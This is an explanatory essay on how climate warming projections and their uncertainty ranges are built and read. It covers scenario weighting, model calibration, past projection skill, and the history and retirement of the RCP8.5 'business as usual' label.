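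For the Medium scenario, the IPCC's likely range of 0.27–0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 gives 2.1–3.1°C of warming. Hausfather's range of 2.2–3.9°C is wider mostly because it is a 90% range. If the uncertainty in warming per 1,000 billion tonnes is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.18°C, its 90% range is about 0.15–0.75°C, which gives 1.8–3.5°C for the Medium scenario. That is as wide as Hausfather's range but about 0.4°C lower, probably in large part because it includes only warming from future CO2.

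Jiang and colleagues mistakenly describe 0.27–0.63°C as the IPCC's "very likely" range, a 90% interval. They also give the IPCC's standard deviation as 0.18°C, so that range is only one standard deviation either side of 0.45°C. Their label makes the IPCC seem much more certain than it is.

### How observations constrain a simple climate model

The 841 versions of FaIR differ in settings such as climate sensitivity, ocean heat uptake and the strength of aerosol cooling. Many combinations of these settings would not reproduce the past climate, so researchers simulate the past with a large number of combinations and keep a set that fits the evidence. Hausfather's versions match historical warming, the measured heat content of the ocean and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. Their median sensitivity is 3°C, with a 5–95% range of 2.0–5.1°C.

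Requiring FaIR to match past observations links its settings to each other. A version with high sensitivity can reproduce the warming since 1850 only if something held back that warming, such as strong aerosol cooling or rapid ocean heat uptake. If ocean heat uptake held it back, the simulated ocean must also have gained about as much heat as the real one. Combining the worst case for every setting would therefore exaggerate the spread, because that combination may not match the past.

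Because researchers tuned FaIR to the IPCC's assessed sensitivity, its agreement with the IPCC about the warming in a scenario does not independently confirm that sensitivity. If the assessment is too low, FaIR's results are probably too low as well. The match is also imperfect. For the highest of the older scenarios, Hausfather's median warming for 2081–2100 is 0.1–0.3°C below the IPCC's, which shows that two reasonable ways of fitting the same evidence can differ by a few tenths of a degree.

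### Why the spread of complex models is not a probability range

Before 2021, the usual way to show uncertainty was to plot the projections of all the available Earth system models and shade the area they covered. Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022), in *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, explain why such a band has no clear probability. The models are an "ensemble of opportunity", a collection of whatever modelling groups happened to build, and it was not designed to cover the plausible ways a climate could behave. The models also share limitations, such as coarse resolution and missing processes, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

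Some of the models are also closely related. Jiang and colleagues grouped 51 simulations into 37 model families so that groups with several versions would not count several times. But the 37 still include pairs such as CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM, or EC-Earth3 and EC-Earth3-Veg, so treating each family as independent partly double-counts similar models.

Allan and colleagues report that the models built for the sixth phase of CMIP (CMIP6), which supplied the IPCC's 2021 report, had a higher average sensitivity than the IPCC's best estimate and a wider range than its very likely range. They attribute the rise in average sensitivity since the previous generation of models to a cloud feedback about 20% stronger. In the model set that Roe and Baker used, the formula for sensitivity shows that a 20% increase in cloud feedback, from 0.22 to about 0.26, would raise sensitivity from 3.2°C to 3.6°C.

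Climate scientists call the most sensitive CMIP6 models "hot models". Some CMIP6 models also simulated more past warming than observations allow, and others less. A plain average of all the models would have overstated future warming, so the IPCC did not rely on the models alone. The hot models are still useful for studying, for example, rainfall in a world 3°C warmer, as long as researchers compare models at the same level of warming rather than in the same year.

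### Does the evidence point higher or lower?

The IPCC's method relies on expert judgement. Researchers have tried to replace some of that judgement with statistics, but their results do not all shift the estimates in the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues weighted each of the 37 CMIP6 model families by how well it matched observed temperatures. Seven families got weights near zero. A NASA model got the highest weight, 0.11, and most of the other highly weighted models had moderate sensitivity. The weighted average is 0.58°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, nearly 30% above the IPCC's central estimate, with a 90% range of 0.37–0.79°C.

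Sansom and colleagues fitted simple physical models to an older generation of climate models and to observed temperatures. They estimated less warming than previous estimates had, with a narrower range and a much smaller chance of exceeding 2°C. They tested their method by treating climate models, one at a time, as the real world and checking whether the method correctly predicted each model's future. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs on past temperatures from years not used for fitting. Both methods passed, so these tests evidently do not settle which result is right.

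There are two reasons to discount part of the higher estimate. First, the model weights are based on only nine years of observations, 2016 to 2024. The world warms by about 0.24°C in nine years at the current rate, and natural variability can shift a single year's temperature by at least that much, so some models may have received high weights by chance. Second, the estimate relates total temperature to cumulative CO2 in simulations that also include methane, aerosols and other influences. It therefore probably attributes some of their warming to CO2, whereas the IPCC's figure is for CO2 alone.

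Applying the higher slope to the Medium scenario supports this reading. The result is 1.37°C + (2.814 × 0.58°C) ≈ 3.0°C, close to Hausfather's median of 2.9°C, which explicitly includes the other substances, so the apparent disagreement over warming per tonne almost disappears for this scenario. Jiang and colleagues report that Li and Cummins, who also weighted models, estimated a sensitivity of 3.3°C in 2024, with a 95% interval of 3.18–3.44°C. The central value is well within the IPCC's likely range, but such a narrow interval is hard to accept when the models share so many limitations.

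### How past projections turned out

Researchers can check a projection once the years it covers have passed, but they have to allow for emissions or other influences that differed from the scenario. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, through 2017.

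"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared the rate of warming in 17 projections with observations. Ten were consistent, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. The paper then divided each projection's warming by the increase in forcing that its modellers had assumed, and divided observed warming by the estimated actual increase. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

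The best-known case is the set of three scenarios that NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 and that featured in testimony to the US Congress. Scenario A had very high emissions, Scenario C had drastic cuts, and Hansen's team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". The skill scores in the table come from Hausfather and colleagues. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score below 0 is worse than assuming no warming.

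| Hansen's 1988 scenario | Assumed forcing | Projected warming | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grew 97% faster than observed | Too high | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Grew 27% faster than observed | Too high, by about 54% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | Too low | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated warming largely because its forcing was too high, especially from methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Its warming was 54% too high but its forcing grew only 27% too fast, so the model produced roughly 20% more warming per unit of forcing than the world experienced. Hausfather and colleagues still count this as consistent with observations because estimates of actual forcing are so uncertain. Hansen's model was therefore reasonable, but it may have been somewhat too sensitive.

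Scenario C looks better before the correction than after it. The correction assumes that warming rises in step with forcing, but when forcing levels off, the surface keeps warming as the ocean continues to warm, so the ratio of warming to forcing looks too high. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) also notes that the correction works poorly when forcing does not change roughly linearly. The correction is therefore less useful for scenarios where emissions fall sharply.

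The count of 14 out of 17 also slightly overstates the models' accuracy. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, so correcting for forcing did not improve the typical projection. Part of the rise from 10 to 14 may reflect the wide uncertainty in actual forcing, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Several models from the 1970s also got the temperature right partly because two errors cancelled out. Leaving out the delay caused by the ocean made them warm too fast, and leaving out every greenhouse gas except CO2 made them warm too slowly.

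Even so, Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. That is good evidence that models can calculate the warming from a given forcing over a few decades. It is much weaker evidence about the carbon cycle, since most of the projections overestimated CO2 concentrations, some by up to 40 parts per million. It also cannot show how feedbacks would behave at 3°C or 4°C of warming, which the world has not yet reached. The IPCC's 2021 report plotted a selection of the same projections again, using a newer temperature record and observations up to 2020, though its estimates of actual forcing still ended in 2017.

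## Why are the ends of the full range not best estimates?

The full range of warming by 2100 across the seven CMIP7 scenarios, including the climate uncertainty in each, is 1.1–4.4°C. Warming would reach 4.4°C only if two unlikely things happened together. Emissions would have to follow the High scenario, which its designers consider near the limit of what is plausible, and the climate would have to respond more strongly than in 95% of Hausfather's runs of that scenario. Warming of only 1.1°C would require very fast emission cuts and an unusually weak climate response.

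Even if emissions were certain to follow High, the best estimate of warming would be that scenario's median, 3.3°C, and the chance of passing 4.4°C would be 5%. Any doubt about High lowers both figures, because every other scenario in the set has less warming. So no set of probabilities for the seven scenarios can make 4.4°C, the top of the full range, a best estimate, and the same is true of the bottom. Emissions would have to be far above High, like those of the old SSP5-8.5, for 4.4°C to be a central estimate.

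### Adding up the chances

A forecast needs a probability, or weight, for each scenario. The overall chance of exceeding a temperature is the sum of each scenario's weight multiplied by the chance of exceeding that temperature within the scenario. If High has a weight of 20% and a 5% chance of exceeding 4.4°C, it contributes 20% × 5% = 1%. The other scenarios add a little more, since a very strong climate response could take Medium past 4.4°C too.

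### A historical test: 1.4–5.8°C

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 if governments adopted no climate policy. The range came from running 35 of the 40 SRES emissions scenarios through a simple climate model tuned to imitate seven complex ones. The IPCC did not assign a probability to the range.

Later that year, Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, expressed the range in terms of probability. They accounted for uncertainty in emissions, climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle, aerosol cooling, and how quickly heat mixes into the deep ocean. The SRES report had not assigned likelihoods to its scenarios, so they weighted all 35 equally. For sensitivity they treated 1.5–4.5°C as a 90% interval, although the IPCC had never given a confidence level for that range.

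Next they divided the distribution of each physical input into equally likely slices, 25 for sensitivity and five for each of the other three, and ran the model for every combination, a total of 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 runs. Each combination was equally likely, so the share of runs above a given temperature was the chance of exceeding it.

| Percentile | 1st | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th | 99th |
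|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, 1990–2100 | 1.3°C | 1.7°C | 2.4°C | 3.1°C | 3.8°C | 4.9°C | 5.6°C |

The 90% interval for warming was 1.7–4.9°C. The IPCC's range of 1.4–5.8°C covered nearly 98% of the distribution, with a 1.7% chance of less warming and a 0.6% chance of more.

The upper tail came out this thin even though Wigley and Raper included uncertainty in the carbon cycle, which the IPCC's range left out. Adding it raised the 99th percentile from 5.3°C to 5.5°C and moved the median by less than 0.1°C. Aerosols and ocean mixing made even less difference. Replacing their log-normal distribution for sensitivity with a uniform one, in which every value between two limits is equally likely, raised the median by about 0.2°C. A small part of the gap at the top came from their correction of an error in an ozone formula, which by itself lowered the IPCC's highest projections by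 up to 0.2°C.

Wigley and Raper acknowledged that their simple model could not produce climate "surprises", rapid changes that occur when the system does not respond in proportion to the forcing, and that they did not test whether the model's basic structure was wrong. Accounting for either could widen the interval. The SRES scenarios were also not meant to span every possibility.

Other omissions probably made the high end seem more likely than it is. Some of the highest scenarios imply so much ground-level ozone that governments would probably act to reduce the pollution, which could lower the forcing in 2100 by up to 1 watt per square metre. Severe warming might also slow the economic growth that those scenarios assume, though Wigley and Raper noted that slower growth need not mean lower emissions. They also expected governments to respond to rapid warming by cutting emissions. If so,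 high emissions and a strong climate response would be less likely to occur together than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

The IPCC's *Global Mean Responses from Different Scenarios* (2007) calls the equal weights given to the scenarios the study's "most controversial assumption". (It also misprints the top of the 90% interval as 4°C instead of 4.9°C, an error that anyone quoting the study second-hand may repeat.) However, the finding about the top end depends little on the exact weights, because doubling the weight of every scenario that can reach 5.8°C would at most double the chance of passing it, from 0.6% to 1.2%.

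### The same sum with the 2026 scenarios

A smaller version of the calculation needs only three rows of the CMIP7 table. Suppose emissions will follow Low, Medium or High, with weights of 20%, 60% and 20%. These weights are illustrative and not based on evidence.

The chance of passing 4°C within each scenario comes from a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of warming follows a normal distribution. Like Hausfather's ranges, this curve has a longer upper tail. For High, the median is 3.3°C and the 95th percentile is 4.4°C. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(4.4 ÷ 3.3) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.175. A temperature of 4°C is then ln(4 ÷ 3.3) ÷ 0.175 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is 13.6%. The calculation is the same for the other two scenarios.

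| Scenario | Chance of more than 4°C if followed | Contribution with weights 20/60/20 | Contribution with weights 50/45/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Medium | 3.7% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| High | 13.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | | about 5% | about 2.4% |

Hausfather puts the chance of warming reaching 4°C by 2100 under Medium at about 3%, so the log-normal curve slightly overstates that chance. Using 3% instead would lower the total for the 20/60/20 weights to about 4.5%.

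With those weights, the median of the combined distribution is 2.8°C and the 5–95% range is about 1.5–4.0°C. The 95th percentile of High, 4.4°C, is near the 98th percentile of the combined distribution, with only about a 1.6% chance of being exceeded. Someone more hopeful about climate policy might choose 50% for Low, 45% for Medium and 5% for High. With the physics unchanged, those weights halve the chance of passing 4°C and lower the median to 2.4°C and the 5–95% range to about 1.3–3.7°C.

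Under the 20/60/20 weights, Medium contributes almost as much as High to the chance of passing 4°C, and under 50/45/5 it contributes more than twice as much. Passing 4°C is more likely if High happens, but Medium has more weight. Much of the risk of severe warming therefore comes from fairly ordinary emissions combined with a strong climate response, so 4°C remains possible even if the High scenario is ruled out.

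Sarofim, Smith and colleagues found a similar effect with far more detailed inputs in their 2024 paper, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*. They combined 10,000 equally probable emissions paths, based on experts' judgements, with 1,001 settings of FaIR. Only 0.03% of the paths had higher CO2 emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, but 0.5% of the combined runs, a share more than fifteen times as large, passed 8.5 watts per square metre, the forcing that gives that scenario its name. This was mainly because feedbacks in the carbon cycle and in methane can raise concentrations beyond what the emissions alone would produce. Both chances are small, but a scenario's forcing or temperature is not necessarily as implausible as its emissions.

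### Four misreadings

Under the 20/60/20 weights, warming would exceed 4.4°C about one time in sixty, so it is a mistake to plan for 4.4°C as the expected outcome, though planning for it as a precaution may be sensible. It is also a mistake to take comfort from the cool end, because warming has only about a 1% chance of staying below 1.3°C. The Low scenario has a 5% chance of staying below that level and a weight of 20%, and the Medium and High scenarios add practically nothing.

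The midpoint of the full range is also an unreliable best estimate, even though it looks more moderate than the ends. It depends only on the two ends, so it doesn't change when the probability between them shifts, and it matches the median only by chance. The midpoint of 1.4–5.8°C is 3.6°C, half a degree above Wigley and Raper's median. For the three CMIP7 scenarios, the full range is 1.3–4.4°C and the midpoint is about 2.9°C. That is very close to the median under the 20/60/20 weights, but half a degree above it under 50/45/5.

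Readers used to 90% intervals may mistake a full range for one. Anyone who read 1.4–5.8°C that way would have assumed a 5% chance of warming above 5.8°C, about eight times the probability Wigley and Raper calculated. A full range can also contain less than 90% of the probability. A source that reports only the medians of Low, Medium and High would give a range of 1.8–3.3°C, which contains only about 65% of the probability under the 20/60/20 weights. The range that includes climate uncertainty contains about 97%.

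Even for a single scenario, the ends of the range depend on which runs a source includes. For the high SRES scenario A2, the IPCC gave a range of 3.0–5.2°C above 1980–2000 levels, which covered one standard deviation either side of the mean and allowed for uncertainty in the carbon cycle. Across all the runs for A2, warming ranged from 2.7°C to 7.1°C.

The least obvious error is to treat every scenario as equally likely. Four of the seven CMIP7 scenarios have medians of 2.3°C or lower, but this does not mean that the chance of such an outcome is four in seven. If all seven were equally likely, log-normal curves would give about a 3.3% chance of passing 4°C. If the designers had left out Very Low and Low-to-Negative, the same method would give 4.6%, although the world's emissions would be no different. Wigley and Raper also weighted scenarios equally, but they did so knowingly because they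 lacked better weights, and they said that the assumption needed more investigation.

### How the share due to emissions grows

The relative importance of the two uncertainties changes over time. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, split the spread of projections from 15 climate models, each run under the same three scenarios, into three parts. They fitted a smooth curve to each simulation and counted the deviations from it as natural variability. Model uncertainty was the spread between models under the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty was the spread between scenarios after averaging over the models. They measured each part as a variance (the square of the standard deviation) because the variances of independent uncertainties add up.

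Over the first decade or two, natural variability and model differences accounted for most of the spread. The choice of scenario contributed very little for about 30 years, because emissions paths take time to diverge and their cumulative totals take longer. The three scenarios, which started in 2000, gave nearly the same warming until around 2025. By the ninth decade, scenario choice was the largest source of spread over much of the globe, though not near the poles, where models differ most about feedbacks.

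The scenarios still overlap around the middle of the century. *Uncertainty*, a chapter from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), shows that the slowest-warming simulation of SSP5-8.5 has less warming at that point than the fastest-warming simulation of SSP1-1.9.

Hawkins and Sutton also divided the uncertainty by the expected warming and found that this ratio was smallest about 40 years ahead. By then the warming is large compared with natural swings, but the scenarios have not yet spread far apart. For the British Isles, where natural swings are larger, the ratio was smallest about 65 years ahead.

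They warned that their estimates were probably too low for every source, partly because the models left out carbon-cycle feedbacks. They used three equally weighted scenarios to represent all possible emissions. In a footnote, they cautioned readers not to assume that the average of all the simulations was the best prediction, but critics still thought the original chart gave that impression.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) redrew the chart in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* because an average of scenarios without probabilities is no more likely to come true than any one of them. They repeated the analysis with newer models and checked it against seven sets of simulations, each made by running one model many times under the same scenario from slightly different starting points. For global temperature, the original method held up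 well, and differences between scenarios again became the largest source of uncertainty by about mid-century.

The shares changed a good deal between generations of models, however. Lehner and colleagues also mapped the split for local temperature and averaged it over the globe. For 2045–2054, scenarios accounted for 65% of the variance with CMIP5 models but 26% with CMIP6 models. For 2085–2094, the shares were 74% and 54%. Climate sensitivity varied more among the CMIP6 models, which increased the models' share of the variance. The CMIP6 scenarios also began to diverge about nine years later, so they had less time to spread apart.

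These shares also depend on how the scenarios are weighted, as a rough calculation from the published medians and 90% ranges shows. If the four older scenarios from SSP1-2.6 to SSP5-8.5 are equally likely, the differences between them account for about three-quarters of the variance in end-of-century warming. If Low, Medium and High are weighted 20/60/20, the share drops to about half. Designers spread their scenarios widely on purpose, so treating them as equally likely exaggerates how much of the uncertainty about actual warming comes from emissions.

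Studies that assign probabilities to emissions paths attribute a smaller share of the uncertainty in warming to emissions. Sarofim and colleagues found that emissions became the main source of uncertainty in forcing by mid-century, while the climate's response remained the larger source of uncertainty in temperature through 2100. This is because climate sensitivity and ocean heat uptake affect temperature directly but have much less influence on forcing.

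*Certainties and Uncertainties* (Sarofim, 2026) recalculated the split of the variance with a more careful statistical method and measured warming from 2020, when the emissions paths begin to diverge. Natural variability accounted for more than half the variance for about the first 14 years, and emissions overtook the climate's response only after about 100 years. The analysis used 398 of the 10,000 emissions paths, and Sarofim expected some details to change. A later post in the same newsletter, *Simulations Revisited* (The Saraph Report), used another method, which substantially changed the split for sea level.

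Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result with a separate statistical model of emissions. Emissions accounted for about 36% of the variance in their projected warming to 2100, the climate's response for 43% and the remaining scatter for 21%. Extremes are rare because these three sources vary independently. Their separate standard deviations are about 0.22°C, 0.24°C and 0.17°C. The combined standard deviation is 0.37°C, compared with 0.64°C if all three always deviated in the same direction.

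Such studies could still underestimate the share for emissions if they understate the uncertainty in future emissions. Jiang and colleagues built their emissions paths with a method that Liu and Raftery published in 2021. Sarofim and colleagues point out that the 5th percentile of Liu and Raftery's distribution is above 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100, while the 5th percentile of Sarofim and colleagues' own distribution is below zero. Because Liu and Raftery's method nearly rules out net-zero emissions by 2100, it leaves out much of the low side of the range, so 36% is more likely to be too low than too high.

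## How did the highest scenario come to be called business as usual?

The best-documented case of people mistaking the top of a range for a best estimate is RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways published in 2011. The IPCC's 2013 report projected 4.3°C of warming under it by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2–5.4°C. Over the following decade, many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated it as the future to expect unless governments acted, although its developers had not meant it that way.

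### A baseline picked for being high

A baseline scenario assumes no new climate policy, but baselines can make different assumptions about population, economic growth and fuel. As a result, published baselines varied widely around 2010. RCP8.5 had higher forcing than about 90% of them, according to Hausfather (2019), *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*. Its forcing was at about the 98th percentile of all published scenarios, including those with climate policy, though about 40 had forcing that high.

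Emissions that high require several factors to push them up at once. RCP8.5 combines high population growth, slow technological progress and heavy coal use. Detlef van Vuuren, who coordinated the work on the RCPs, told Hausfather that a forcing of 6–7 watts per square metre can come about in many more ways, including middling assumptions throughout, or high population growth with low economic growth, or the reverse. The later SSP work supports this, since only one of its five storylines, SSP5, could produce a baseline of 8.5, while the middle storyline gave 6.5–7.3.

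Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan for the RCPs in 2010, also warned researchers not to use RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three pathways. Each pathway came from a different integrated assessment model, with its own assumptions about society and technology. The gap in warming between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 therefore reflects those differences as well as the effect of climate policy. A proper baseline would keep the same model and assumptions and remove only the policy.

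### How the label spread

The phrase came from the scenario's own modellers. Keywan Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario" in the 2011 paper that documented it. They meant that it was at the upper end of the scenarios without climate policy, but readers repeated "business as usual" without "high-emission". Riahi later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer with what I meant".

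The socio-economic storylines arrived in 2017, about five years late, which made things worse. Until then, RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to compare crop yields or floods with and without such policy. Hundreds of papers called it business as usual. Hausfather blames a breakdown in communication between energy modellers, who knew how RCP8.5 compared with other baselines, and climate modellers, who received little more than a set of concentrations. By 2019, said Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher at the Norwegian institute CICERO, only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" understood why the pathways existed.

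Journalists then reported on the papers. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* audited its own climate coverage and found 54 articles about RCP8.5 studies, according to Pielke's *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment went further and suggested that the world's emissions were already following the scenario.

Part of the trouble is that "business as usual" can mean either a world without climate policy or the world to expect if things carry on as they are. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*, quotes Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who in 2021 defended the label as "100% accurate". They had described RCP8.5 as a fossil-fuelled pathway with no climate policies, so they were right in the first sense. But it was one of many such pathways,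 and most readers probably understood the label in the second sense.

The IPCC said in 2022 that high-end scenarios help researchers explore severe risks, but that nobody should present them as business as usual. *RCP-8.5*, an article on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, quotes the statement.

### The quarrel over coal

RCP8.5 assumes that coal use increases fivefold by 2100. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that this increase was "exceptionally unlikely" and asked whether the world had that much recoverable coal, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) recount in *Factcheck*. The scenario has people turning coal into liquid fuel for vehicles once oil runs short, which no country does on anything like that scale.

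The assumption looked less strange when the scenario was new. Global CO2 emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and China was building coal plants very rapidly. Ritchie himself told Scientific American's *The Worst Climate Scenarios May No Longer Be the Most Likely* that RCP8.5 is what results if that boom continues for ninety years or more. Some critics at the time thought that baselines were too low. Pielke and co-authors wrote in 2008 that the shift away from carbon that many baselines assumed would happen on its own was "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst". Hausfather quotes them in a 2025 Skeptical Science article, *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios*. Their criticism did not imply that coal use would grow as much as in RCP8.5, but it shows how different the outlook was.

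Coal use has been roughly flat since 2013, and the cost of solar and wind power has collapsed. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters published a comment in *Nature* asking researchers to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". They were worried about policy as well as accuracy. Going from 3°C of warming to well below 2°C takes far less investment than going from 5°C, so a baseline of 5°C makes the Paris Agreement's targets look hopelessly expensive. (It also flatters those targets, by crediting them with preventing damage that was never likely.)

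Experts disagreed about how unlikely RCP8.5 was. Hausfather's 2019 article cites a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. It also cites a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35%.

Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, defended RCP8.5 on different grounds, saying that scientists want to know how their models simulate a world 5°C warmer. That is a good reason to run the scenario, and Hausfather accepts it, but it doesn't bear on whether "business as usual" is the right name for it.

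### Did emissions follow RCP8.5?

In 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy of the Woods Hole Research Center made the most direct defence of the label. They pointed out that total CO2 emissions since the scenario began were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They also found that RCP8.5 was the best match out to mid-century under current and stated policies. They argued that using a lower pathway to describe the previous fifteen years would assume emission cuts that had not happened.

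Hausfather and Peters replied in print that RCP8.5 was a problematic scenario for near-term emissions. *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from the Canadian climate research centre PCIC, reviewed parts of the debate for planners. Peters had already made what seems the most telling point in 2019: "All scenarios will look like they are on track in the early years". Modellers start every scenario from the same base year, and the paths take time to separate.

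A running total is also slow to show a change of direction. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, or some 600 billion tonnes in fifteen years. If emissions grow faster than in a scenario for the first half of that period and slower for the second, the two totals can match almost exactly while the yearly figures diverge. Something like this seems to have happened. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 up to the early 2010s, then flattened, and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

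The mid-century claim has become less plausible. In the current-policy Medium scenario, CO2 emissions average about 37 billion tonnes a year to 2100, less than the world emits now, whereas in RCP8.5 they triple by then.

### The retirement and the president's post

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the CMIP7 scenarios on 7 April 2026 and wrote that the previous set's high emission levels "have become implausible". Retiring those levels means that modelling groups will not simulate them in the new round, but researchers can still use the old simulations.

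On 16 May, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and wrote that the "United Nations TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". The White House amplified the post (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The administration had already attacked the scenario in a May 2025 executive order, which listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order correctly noted that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

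Trump's post was wrong about the IPCC's role. The IPCC assesses scenarios but does not produce or own them, as it pointed out in a statement. The new set comes from ScenarioMIP, under the World Climate Research Programme. Others made the same mistake. *De Volkskrant* had run a front-page story on 4 May with a headline about the UN climate panel dropping its doomsday scenario, and even Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, wrote that the IPCC might drop it.

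Calling RCP8.5 "wrong" is inaccurate, because it gave a projection, not a forecast. In a Carbon Brief interview, Prof Detlef van Vuuren compared the scenario to allowing for traffic jams on a drive to Paris. Arriving on time does not show that it was a mistake to consider them. This is a fair defence of the people who built RCP8.5, but not of those who presented it as the expected outcome.

Gavin Schmidt answered that updating the scenarios was routine. Each round of model runs needs scenarios that continue from observed emissions, and the year in which they take over has moved from 2000 to 2005, 2014 and now 2023. Schmidt also objected to critics who treat every mention of RCP8.5 as misconduct. Pielke, for example, counts more than 2,600 studies that used high-end scenarios in the first months of 2026, but that count doesn't measure how many presented those scenarios as likely.

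The update was routine, as Schmidt says, but Pielke's main complaint is about how people used the old scenarios. Schmidt concedes much of this, agreeing that people who plan for adaptation have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely outcome. Schmidt proposes updating the pathways every year instead of every decade.

People may already be starting to treat the new top scenario as business as usual too. Pielke noticed that van Vuuren, speaking to *de Volkskrant*, stressed the High scenario's roughly 3.5°C rather than the Medium scenario's figure. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) warns bluntly that High is not a baseline, and the scenario's designers agree.

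### Is SSP3-7.0 implausible too?

Pielke says the designers declared three scenarios implausible: RCP8.5, its successor SSP5-8.5, and SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the 2021 set. Many impact studies use SSP3-7.0.

The sentence in question names only SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention RCP8.5 elsewhere as the precursor of SSP5-8.5, and note that critics had questioned the plausibility of both. They never name SSP3-7.0. Pielke was more careful in his first announcement, which Human Progress reprinted. He wrote that the new framework had "eliminated" the three scenarios, which is accurate but equally true of every other scenario in the old set.

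The stronger claim rests on a reasonable inference. High is supposed to be as high as plausible, and Hausfather calculates that SSP3-7.0 has about a third more CO2 emissions between 2024 and 2100, 5,140 billion tonnes against 3,820. Its median warming is also higher, at 3.7°C against 3.3°C. If High is the upper limit of what is plausible, SSP3-7.0 exceeds that limit.

However, the emissions gap between High and SSP3-7.0 was much smaller when the paper came out. By Pielke's figures, the placeholder version of High had 4,349 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels, and the final version cut this to 3,438. If land-use emissions were similar in both versions, the April placeholder totalled about 4,700 billion tonnes, within a tenth of SSP3-7.0. So the designers had less reason then to call SSP3-7.0 implausible, and they did not. With the final numbers, "above the range its designers consider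 plausible" is a fair description of SSP3-7.0's emissions, but not of its median warming of 3.7°C, which is well inside High's 5–95% range.

### Was the fall of 1.7°C progress?

The people who made the new scenarios tend to say the highest one is lower than before because the world has made progress on emissions. Chris Smith, one of them, told McSweeney and colleagues that "Back in 2010, RCP8.5 wasn't an implausible future" and that bending the emissions curve had since made it implausible. Pielke argues that the high scenarios were always off target because they assumed a dramatic expansion of coal.

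Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the fall happened partly because emissions had followed a middle path for fifteen years. That does not explain why emissions took that path.

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster say both sides have a point. They estimate that 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the Medium scenario reflects real progress. To get this figure, they replace RCP8.5 with a more typical baseline, the average of the baselines in the IPCC's 2022 scenario database. That average leads to about 3.5°C of warming, compared with 2.8°C for the version of Medium they used.

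Everything hangs on the starting point, and other choices are defensible. The table sets them against the same 2.8°C.

| What the world was heading for | Warming in 2100 | Fall to 2.8°C |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | about 4.5°C | 1.7°C |
| Median baseline when researchers designed RCP8.5 | about 4°C | 1.2°C |
| Climate Action Tracker's 2015 estimate for policies then in force | 3.6°C | 0.8°C |
| Average baseline in the IPCC's 2022 database | about 3.5°C | 0.7°C |

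The 4°C figure comes from Hausfather's 2025 article, which also called the split between progress and implausible assumptions largely unknowable. No one can observe a world in which solar panels stayed expensive and governments did nothing, so an average of published baselines is only a stand-in for it.

The 0.7°C figure may be too low, because modellers ran many of the scenarios in the 2022 database in the 2010s, when clean energy was already getting cheaper, and the baselines include some of that progress. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the average too low as a guide to the outlook in 2011. If Pielke is right about coal, though, the coal-heavy baselines pull the average up, and 0.7°C is too high. His claim that all the RCP and SSP scenarios depended on a return to coal goes too far. In the SSP database, coal use in 2100 ranges from about today's level in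 some baselines to many times that in others.

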